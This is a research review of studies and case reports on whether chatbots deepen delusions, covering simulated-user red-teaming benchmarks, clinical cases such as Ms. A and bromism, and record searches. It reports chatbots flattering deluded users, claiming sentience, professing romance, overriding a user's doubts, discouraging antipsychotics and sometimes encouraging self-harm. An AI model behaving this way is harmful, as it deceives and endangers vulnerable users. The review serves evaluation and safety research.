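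Nicholls and colleagues repeated two of their tests five times each. Grok encouraged Lee's veiled talk of suicide in four of the five repeats and hedged in the other, so its failure rate on that message could be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Claude answered the other message safely all five times, but that result alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Claude's low average risk over 39 replies to varied messages is better evidence of its safety.

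### Letting software run the conversations

Researchers who want 800 conversations automate them, because no one can play Lee that many times. One early benchmark, *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), used fixed scripts, from which the Montreal science communicator borrowed messages. A clinician wrote eight 12-message stories, each in two versions. The user states the delusion and the dangerous plan openly in one version and only hints at them in the other. The researchers ran every script once on each of eight models, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

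In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested outside help in the six turns where the judge looked for it. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested help in 4.56 of the six turns on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 0.69. With a single run per script, the result for any one story is unreliable, but a gap this wide across 16 scripts is unlikely to be due to chance. Models also did worse when the user hinted rather than speaking plainly. Conrad got a harmful answer from Replika in the same way, by talking about heaven rather than suicide, so this part of the video probably reflects a general weakness.

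*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 improvises the user's messages in response to the chatbot, which a script can't do. The study combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations.

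The simulated user had instructions to stay in character and look for ways to make the chatbot fail, but it could not ask outright for dangerous instructions. It stopped after ten turns or as soon as it judged that it had succeeded, rather like a creator who keeps talking until something striking happens. The results therefore describe chatbots under pressure rather than in everyday use. But Weilnhammer and colleagues also counted the conversations in which the simulated user did not succeed. As a control, they simulated healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved better with them.

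Psychosis and mania brought out the most concerning behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

In the first tests, Claude models also played the user and judged the replies, which may have favoured Claude. The researchers therefore retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score nearly doubled, to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's score of 3.02, but a Claude model judged GPT-5, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine models, but its margin is less certain than it appeared from the first scores.

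Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the exchanges. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as another clinician would. But clinicians often disagreed about how concerning a reply was, so small differences between models on this scale deserve little trust. Microsoft AI, which employs one of the lead researchers, paid for these ratings. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine models tested.

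Researchers can also use software to rewind a conversation, which creators can't do with a filmed one. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the original, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. This is causal evidence that a chatbot's own bad reply makes its next bad reply more likely, but it doesn't show what happens to the person reading.

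*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is a still larger study. The team, based mostly at MIT, collected 18 reported cases of people who came to harm after using chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of every case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios in total. It also wrote the users' messages in advance, moving from ordinary conversation to a crisis. Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

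The judge rated about 37 per cent of the replies as making matters worse. GPT-5's replies helped 87 per cent of the time on average across the six conditions, compared with 26 per cent for Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play and companionship. In the psychosis scenarios, Euryale's replies made things worse 61 per cent of the time. All four models became more helpful between the first signs of distress and the fourth stage of a crisis. GPT-5 rose from 76 to 93 per cent, while Euryale barely improved. Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth and most extreme stage. GPT-5 stayed at 92 per cent in that stage, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell to 22 per cent and Euryale to 7 per cent, both below where they had started.

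The ranking may favor GPT-5, since GPT-5 wrote the simulated users and a smaller model from the same family judged the replies. The judge was also given the intended ending of each story, which the chatbot was not, and it did not see the earlier conversation. It could therefore rate a reply as negligent even if the reply seemed reasonable at the time.

The study's size, 157,054 exchanges, is a little misleading too. One analysis finds that the odds of a helpful reply were 23.5 per cent lower for elderly users, with a 95 per cent interval of about 21 to 26 per cent. An interval that narrow makes sense if each exchange is independent evidence, but all of them derive from 18 cases retold by GPT-5. If GPT-5's imitation of elderly people's writing is unrealistic, another 100,000 exchanges will repeat the same error.

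### One message a day for a month

Most of these conversations could be completed in an afternoon, but for *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The user begins by mentioning stress at work and asking whether companies track people's data. Over the following days, he sleeps badly, wonders whether someone is choosing what he sees online, and starts to suspect that his friends, colleagues and family are under the same influence.

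Four psychology students rated how far each reply had moved from taking the messages at face value towards treating them as signs of illness. The differences between models were large:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a clinical problem between days 3 and 6. They advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.
- GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking first did so on days 7 and 14 but never advised the user to take a break from them.
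- GPT-4o took until day 22.
- DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models (Flash and Pro) never got there. They grew more supportive as the user got worse.

Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best scores in *The Psychogenic Machine*, is in the worst group here. The two studies used different stories, which probably explains part of the contradiction. Many of the daily messages are questions about surveillance and algorithms that have sensible factual answers, so a model can keep answering them correctly while missing the pattern. In the earlier benchmark, models also suggested help far less often in stories about hidden connections than in stories about romance or a special mission. Chance may also have played a part, because each model had only one 30-day conversation.

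The studies also disagree about what a good reply is. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill and sending him away on day 3, before it had tried to reassure him or examine his worries. *The Psychogenic Machine* gives credit for every suggestion of outside help, so the same behaviour would have scored well there. The four raters also hardly agreed at first on whether a model had told the user to disengage, because some counted any advice to see a professional. The researchers had to write a stricter definition and code those replies again.

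These disagreements make it risky to quote a single study's ranking, but some patterns recur. Grok did badly in both studies that included it, the Gemini models did poorly in three, and the Claude 4.5 models were consistently quick to respond to signs of illness. Creators are right that several popular chatbots will build on a delusion, often with little encouragement. But rival chatbots quite often would not, so creators can't judge them by testing one product.

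### Newer models

Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. Few results are available yet for models released since the summer of 2026.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten frontier models in 48,540 short simulated conversations. The models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested only 53.1 per cent of the time. The benchmark covers 809 kinds of good and bad behaviour, in areas as different as learning and privacy, so this figure does not measure how often the models reinforce delusions. Experts agreed with the benchmark's LLM judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, whereas guessing would have produced agreement about half the time.

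*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) is a much smaller study that tests the question more directly. It used simulated users to probe Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model in November 2026. The models correctly criticised the user's claims when shown them outside the conversation, but affirmed them within it. When instructed to be honest, they disagreed explicitly, but drifted back to agreement within a few turns once the user returned to the subject.

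Luthra guesses that the model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, though the experiments did not test this. It would fit what Weilnhammer and colleagues saw when they replaced a single bad reply. Most of Luthra's experiments used only Haiku 5.5, and Luthra once calls the model that relapsed "haiku 4.5" in the post, which may be a slip. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Lee, so the relapse may be a weakness of smaller models or of these particular conversations. Either way, a tester who gets one firm correction from a new chatbot should continue for several more turns before calling the problem fixed.

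## What do clinical case reports show that a performance cannot?

Creators' videos and red-teaming studies record what chatbots write to people who are pretending. A clinical case report is the only one of the three that involves a patient who became ill, so only it can describe the illness, including when it began and how it ended.

The medical tests in these reports matter because infections, drugs and hormonal disorders can also cause psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a slight fever after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively. A journalist who had only the messages might not have learned about the fever.

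### The woman who looked for her brother

Pierre and colleagues call their 26-year-old patient Ms. A. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work, but had never used a chatbot. She had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic.

Ms. A started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him, pressing it to "unlock" more, and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

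ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

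Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. Three months later they came back, along with a new belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days without persistent delusions.

In drug safety, doctors often ask whether a reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again. That test is hard to apply to Ms. A. She had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT before her relapse, but several other things had changed as well.

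| | Before first admission | At first discharge | Before second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Sedative available for sleep | Limited by air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Withheld | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Chatbot use | Intensive, GPT-4o | Not reported | Intensive, GPT-5 |

Any of these changes could have contributed to the relapse. Ms. A may also have underlying bipolar disorder, which her doctors had not ruled out at her first discharge, and she described a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues add that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". So she could become deluded without a flattering chatbot, at least after a first episode.

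The logs from the first episode show that ChatGPT encouraged the belief while it was forming, and sometimes discouraged it. They cannot show how firmly Ms. A believed each message as she typed it, or whether she would have become ill that night without the chatbot. She was already short of sleep when she started looking for her brother, so the search may have been an early symptom.

Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of her delusions. This is plausible, but the logs are weaker evidence for it than they look. GPT-4o also went along with Burback and Lee, neither of whom was a real patient. If GPT-4o encouraged most people who presented it with a delusion, an ill person's log would contain encouragement whether or not the encouragement had made them worse, so finding it there would be little evidence that the chatbot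 had harmed them.

### A poisoning that doctors could measure

Doctors could trace the illness much more precisely in Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he had become more paranoid and was hallucinating.

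He had in fact been poisoning himself. After reading about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, he decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. Doctors have known for over a century that bromide can cause psychosis. He improved over three weeks as his doctors treated the poisoning, and he was still well without antipsychotics two weeks after discharge.

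The evidence that bromide made him ill is therefore very strong, but the evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is weaker because the doctors never saw his conversation. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, but they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This test, which a creator could have run just as well, makes the patient's story more believable but doesn't show what he read.

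Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded to questions about the case by citing its terms, under which its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition.

This case has little bearing on whether chatbots deepen delusions, because a single factual answer could have started the whole chain of events, without flattery or a long relationship. For Ms. A, no blood test can measure how much reassurance she took in or separate its effect from that of lost sleep.

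### Cases with more of the history

A Danish case has fewer alternative explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), co-written by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and normal blood tests. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over roughly four weeks of increasingly intense conversation, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market.

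ChatGPT praised the student's ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. Burback, who was only acting, received similar advice about his family and friends. Together, the two conversations make it more likely that the product had this tendency and that Burback's performance did not create it. But only the student then spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave.

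His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family had noticed him sleeping less on a trip eight weeks before his admission. Prolonged sleep loss is therefore a less likely explanation than it was for Ms. A. But he was under a great deal of other stress, as he was finishing a master's thesis, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill. A clean personal history also does not rule out an illness that was about to begin anyway, because everyone who has manic episodes has a first one.

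The student is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard and his co-authors concede that they do not know what would have happened otherwise, but then say they "fully agree" with him. The case is better evidence than Ms. A's that a chatbot played a causal role, but it does not justify that much confidence.

Hindsight is another problem. The student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the full log only after that. The article may have influenced how he explained his illness, although it could not have changed what ChatGPT had already written.

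The log and the long follow-up still corrected several mistakes. The log made his grandiosity much clearer and helped his doctors choose between two diagnoses. During the follow-up, he revealed that he had never taken the antipsychotic they prescribed, and that he had still been psychotic at discharge but knew what to say to be let out. A report written at discharge might have credited the drug for his apparent improvement.

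Shah and Morrin had less information. Their patient became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept about five hours in six nights. They consider the drugs the more likely cause. They read one long conversation, in which ChatGPT praised his grandiose ideas but also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He may have asked it to be supportive in another chat that they did not see.

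The chatbot's influence on his treatment is easier to trace. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he cited advice from a chatbot when he refused it in the emergency department. But he might have refused it anyway because he did not want it. He later accepted olanzapine on the ward, then rejected it again during a second admission, after he had agreed to restrict his chatbot use.

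A careful history can also reveal that the illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had been treated for psychosis for six weeks before his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A journalist who started with those evenings could easily have seen the chatbot as the cause. It may still have interfered with his recovery.

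### Searching whole hospital systems

Doctors tend to write up striking or unfamiliar cases, and journals have little reason to publish more cases like those already in print. Some cases also come to light because patients or their families seek out an expert. Østergaard has received numerous inquiries from chatbot users and relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by searching the notes of every patient in a health system.

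Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and found signs of possible harm in 38 patients. Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, while six involved suicidality or self-harm and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

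In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. That is probably right, but relying on staff notes also makes the rise in cases over time hard to interpret. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and says the study does not establish cause.

The Tennessee search by Bergson and colleagues used a similar method. It began after clinicians noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, as Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) recounts. The researchers searched notes for AI-related words and kept patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. They sorted the resulting 73 patients into three groups:

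- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis.
- 17 had used one neutrally, for instance to find recipes.
- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

In the first group, 17 patients (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the neutral users and 29 per cent of those with delusions about AI. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but clinicians may also take a fuller history, including chatbot use, when they meet a newly psychotic patient. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

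Other collections select their cases more heavily. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* covers 29 legal judgments about people whose delusions involved AI. AI was central to the delusions in 15 of the judgments, and 20 involved danger or violence towards others. Forensic tribunals deal with people who may be dangerous, so the 20 cases don't show how often AI-related delusions lead to violence.

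News coverage is selective in yet another way. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, whereas delusions were most common in the Danish records. Journalists have good reason to cover a death, but anyone who relied on the news alone would misjudge the relative frequency of chatbots' effects.

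Reviews can also make the evidence look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) numbers its sources as cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review article, so its case total is not a count of patients.

### The missing denominator

Record searches leave out most of the people who use chatbots heavily and stay well. Researchers also have little basic data on patients' chatbot use. Surveys of the general public and of chatbot users suggest that roughly 25 to 50 per cent use chatbots for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), but there are few such estimates for people in psychiatric or psychological care.

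OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

We cannot tell from these numbers how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of those users would have been psychotic or suicidal even if they had never opened the app, and some may have received useful help. The two groups overlap, so we should not add their counts together. We also cannot multiply the weekly counts by 52 to get a yearly figure, because the same person may show signs week after week.

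The detection system makes mistakes as well. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and because these cases are so rare, even a tiny error rate matters. A rate of 0.07 per cent is 70 users in every 100,000. If the system wrongly flagged 35 in every 100,000 users, half the apparent cases would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms or whose delusions sound reasonable.

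OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. Yet Bergson and colleagues still cited the October 2025 figures a year later, as did Au Yeung and colleagues in August 2026, who noted that nobody outside the company had validated them. Bergson and colleagues say that their own Tennessee figure of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's numbers. This seems mistaken, because OpenAI's figure for users is five times as high and counts signs of illness from any cause in one week of conversations, whereas the Tennessee figure counts patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worse psychosis.

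OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92 per cent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. The low earlier score fits GPT-5's going along with Lee in September 2025. But the scores measure what the model wrote, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became ill after the update.

### What could show that chatbots make people ill?

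Suppose 2 in every 10,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, whatever software they use. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 160,000 people a year. Many would have talked to ChatGPT while they were becoming ill, so doctors would have plenty of cases to report even if the chatbot were harmless.

Now suppose that using ChatGPT raises the rate to 3 in 10,000. There would be 80,000 extra cases a year, a very serious harm, but a single clinic might hardly notice. If R is the rate among users divided by the rate among otherwise similar non-users, the share of users' cases that are extra is

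(R − 1) / R

In this example R is 1.5, so a third of the cases are extra, but nothing in an individual patient's chat log would reliably identify which third. Augustin and colleagues can therefore accept that the reported cases deserve attention and still conclude that none of them has established a causal relationship. More cases of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would include no comparison with people who stayed well. Researchers have also analysed the chat logs of 19 harmed users, but those logs lack the same comparison.

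Researchers could get that comparison from a case-control study, in which they would ask newly psychotic patients and similar healthy people the same questions about their past chatbot use. The main difficulty is that early psychosis can itself lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but such surveys can't show which came first if they measure both at once. Dated chat logs would help, especially if they showed that heavy use began well before the first symptoms.

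A prospective cohort study would be stronger, because researchers would measure people's beliefs, sleep and chatbot use before anyone became ill. But it would need about 390,000 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 3 cases in 10,000. A study of people already at high risk could be much smaller. If 10 per cent of light users and 15 per cent of heavy users became psychotic, about 700 people in each group would be enough, although the result might not apply to people at ordinary risk.

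Companies could also help researchers study the effects of sudden product changes. The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a good example because users did not choose the date. If researchers could link usage data to health records, with suitable privacy protections, they could check whether admissions among heavy users changed after the switch. Hospital notes alone are a poor substitute. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but ChatGPT's popularity and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing.

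A randomised trial would best control for differences between light and heavy users. No ethics committee should let researchers assign psychotic patients to a chatbot designed to flatter them, but researchers could give some patients a more cautious chatbot or help with limiting their use, give others the usual care, and compare how their delusions changed. Shah and Morrin's patient got better with a "no ChatGPT" rule in his care plan, but he was also sleeping, taking medication for part of the time and avoiding psychedelics.

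Researchers can test part of the mechanism in healthy people. Shah and Morrin cite research suggesting that sycophantic chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and increase their overconfidence. This makes it more plausible that flattery could strengthen a delusion, but a healthy person becoming more certain about politics is very different from what happened to Ms. A.

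## Does a role-played user stand in for a vulnerable one?

A performer can stand in for a vulnerable user by sending the messages that such a person would send or by reacting to the replies as that person would, and can succeed at one but not the other. Because a chatbot bases its replies only on the conversation, a good imitation of a deluded person's messages should draw much the same replies as the real thing. But how those replies affect the reader depends on what the reader already believes.

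### What people wrote during real spirals

A performer's messages are best compared with what people wrote while they were becoming deluded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. These people came through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists. Where the model could be identified, about four in five chats were with GPT-4o, which Burback also used. Jared Moore had previously tested chatbots with simulated users, and called real users' data "the natural next step" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

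The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the logs. Averaged across the 19 users, the results were:

- Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5 per cent of their messages and treated the chatbot as sentient in 20.6 per cent.
- Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user's views in 65 per cent of their messages.
- Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent.
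- Chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent.

The last figure is doubtful. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, most raters agreed with the model's label on only 4 of the 13 messages it had marked as grand significance, compared with 13 of the 14 it had marked as claims of sentience.

Even in these logs, most of what users wrote was not openly delusional. Several conversations also began with ordinary requests, such as for career advice or help with a screenplay, a physics question or ideas for inventions. The user who asked for career advice was later planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

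Attachment was as common as delusion, with all 19 users expressing friendship towards the chatbot and 15 repeatedly expressing romantic interest. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to fall in love. In 14 of the 19 logs, the chatbots repeatedly expressed romantic interest, so Conrad's "therapist" that declared its love looks less like a fluke.

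Chatbots handled crises inconsistently. After 69 user messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9 per cent of the time. After 82 messages about violence, they discouraged it only 16.7 per cent of the time. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 and 33.3 per cent, without explaining the difference. Only three users sent more than four messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two sent more than four about violence, so these rates may largely reflect a few people's conversations.

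Everyone in the study reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. We can therefore use the logs to check whether a performer writes like some people in a spiral, but not whether such messages usually lead to one.

### Where performers depart from the logs

Burback's claim to have been the smartest baby of 1996 is much sillier than a question about physics. It should have been easier for ChatGPT to handle, since Au Yeung and colleagues found that models do worse when the user only hints at a delusion. A chatbot that fails with Burback may therefore fail more often with someone whose theory sounds plausible for the first hundred messages.

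Even if ChatGPT took Burback's claim as a joke and played along, the exchange can expose a fault that affects sincere users, because chatbots can treat them as role-playing too. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined a Qwen model's written reasoning as it replied to messages from real users in spirals. The reasoning frequently justified the replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, the user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", and the model's reasoning called for staying in character as a being of pure love.

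Performers also tend not to doubt what the chatbot tells them, but real users sometimes do. CBS News describes a user named Small who waited at a beach one evening for a woman ChatGPT had promised would come. When Small anxiously asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT replied that it was "absolutely sure". In one of the 19 logs, a user showed the chatbot articles and reports from acquaintances that contradicted its claims, and the chatbot dismissed them.

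Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how often ordinary ChatGPT users resist. When the chatbot endorsed a position the user had stated, 8.2 per cent of those who replied pushed back, for example by asking if it was sure. When it challenged the position, 20.5 per cent did. If a user had an independent 8.2 per cent chance of pushing back after each endorsement, the probability of never doing so in 50 endorsements would be

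0.918⁵⁰ ≈ 0.014

A character who accepts everything for 50 replies would be unusual among ordinary users. The true share of users who would do this is probably higher than an estimate that treats each reaction as independent, because someone who accepts one reply may be more likely to accept the next, and people in a spiral may doubt less.

A character with no doubts can make a chatbot look worse than it is, because the chatbot gets no easy opportunity to correct itself. Hengesbach and Winters's "therapist" briefly corrected itself when the user asked a direct question. But such a character can also hide a serious failure, because a performer who never hesitates won't discover whether the chatbot would override a frightened person's doubts, as ChatGPT did with Small. Overriding those doubts is arguably worse than agreeing with a confident person.

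Deliberate escalation matters more. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled how delusional content passes between users and chatbots. A model in which each influenced the other fitted much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusion, while chatbots kept it going for longer, mostly because their earlier messages influenced their later ones.

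A performer escalates the conversation on purpose, whereas a real user does so because they believe the delusion. If Burback made a wild new claim and ChatGPT's next reply was wild too, we can infer little from that reply about where ChatGPT would have taken the conversation by itself. A creator could learn more by sending several neutral messages after each escalation, such as questions about dinner, and seeing whether the chatbot brings the delusion back.

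A performer is also unlikely to match the volume of these conversations. The largest log contains 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day from the user and chatbot combined.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* avoided the problem of realistic acting by using what real users had written. It took 589 passages, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people and tested how other models would have replied.

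Suppose a passage contains ten user messages. The researchers give the new model the first message and score its reply. They then discard that reply and give the model the first message, the original chatbot's answer and the user's second message. They repeat this until the model has answered all ten, always with the original conversation as its context. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, checks the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. A model's score for each behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it.

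In a replay, every model answers the same real messages, but the user wrote those messages in response to the original chatbot. A model that might have calmed the user down at the start still receives the agitated message the user wrote nine replies later. A live performer can respond to what the chatbot has just written, though performances have other weaknesses.

The table gives the percentage of replies showing four of the behaviours.

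| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
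| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The researchers deliberately chose passages in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour in question, so these failure rates don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. That choice may also help explain why GPT-4o did better in the replay than in the original logs.

The results roughly match those of Nicholls and colleagues, who used one role-played conversation with a fictional man called Lee. In both tests, Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o did much worse than Claude and the newer GPT models, although the studies mostly used different versions of these models, and even the two GPT-4o versions were months apart. This agreement is still the best evidence so far that a performer can write messages that separate dangerous chatbots from safer ones. Nicholls's team had researched Lee carefully, so a comedian's character may not work as well.

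Lee was less useful for comparing the safer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had similar risk scores with him, but in the replay Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions ten times as often as GPT-5.4. A single character may miss situations where two fairly safe models differ.

A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions or claimed to be sentient, but it almost never discouraged self-harm. A creator who played a harmless eccentric could form a good impression of it.

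Newer and larger models were not consistently better, so a creator cannot assume that using one will fix the problem. GPT-4o showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference.

### What another 350 messages did

The researchers also tested whether a longer conversation changes the replies. They placed earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage and gave the longer version to GPT-5.4. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

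This is a substantial rise, but it comes from one model, and only six users contributed passages to the self-harm test. The researchers also had to drop passages with fewer than 350 earlier messages, so the higher figure comes from fewer and longer conversations, which may have been more difficult to begin with. The score also covers all the replies in a passage, including any that followed messages unrelated to self-harm.

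A separate analysis makes it more likely that conversation length itself matters. The researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, since a model might copy what came before. After this adjustment, every extra 100 messages was associated with about four percentage points more delusional behaviour, six points more relationship-building and four points less discouragement of harm. Flattery did not clearly change.

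Nicholls and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-5.2, which became safer as Lee's conversation grew longer. This is most likely because Lee's added messages contained plenty of warning signs. Real people's earlier messages may be more mundane or more affectionate, with fewer such signs. If so, a performer who quickly escalates to wilder claims could make a careful chatbot look safer than it would be with a real user.

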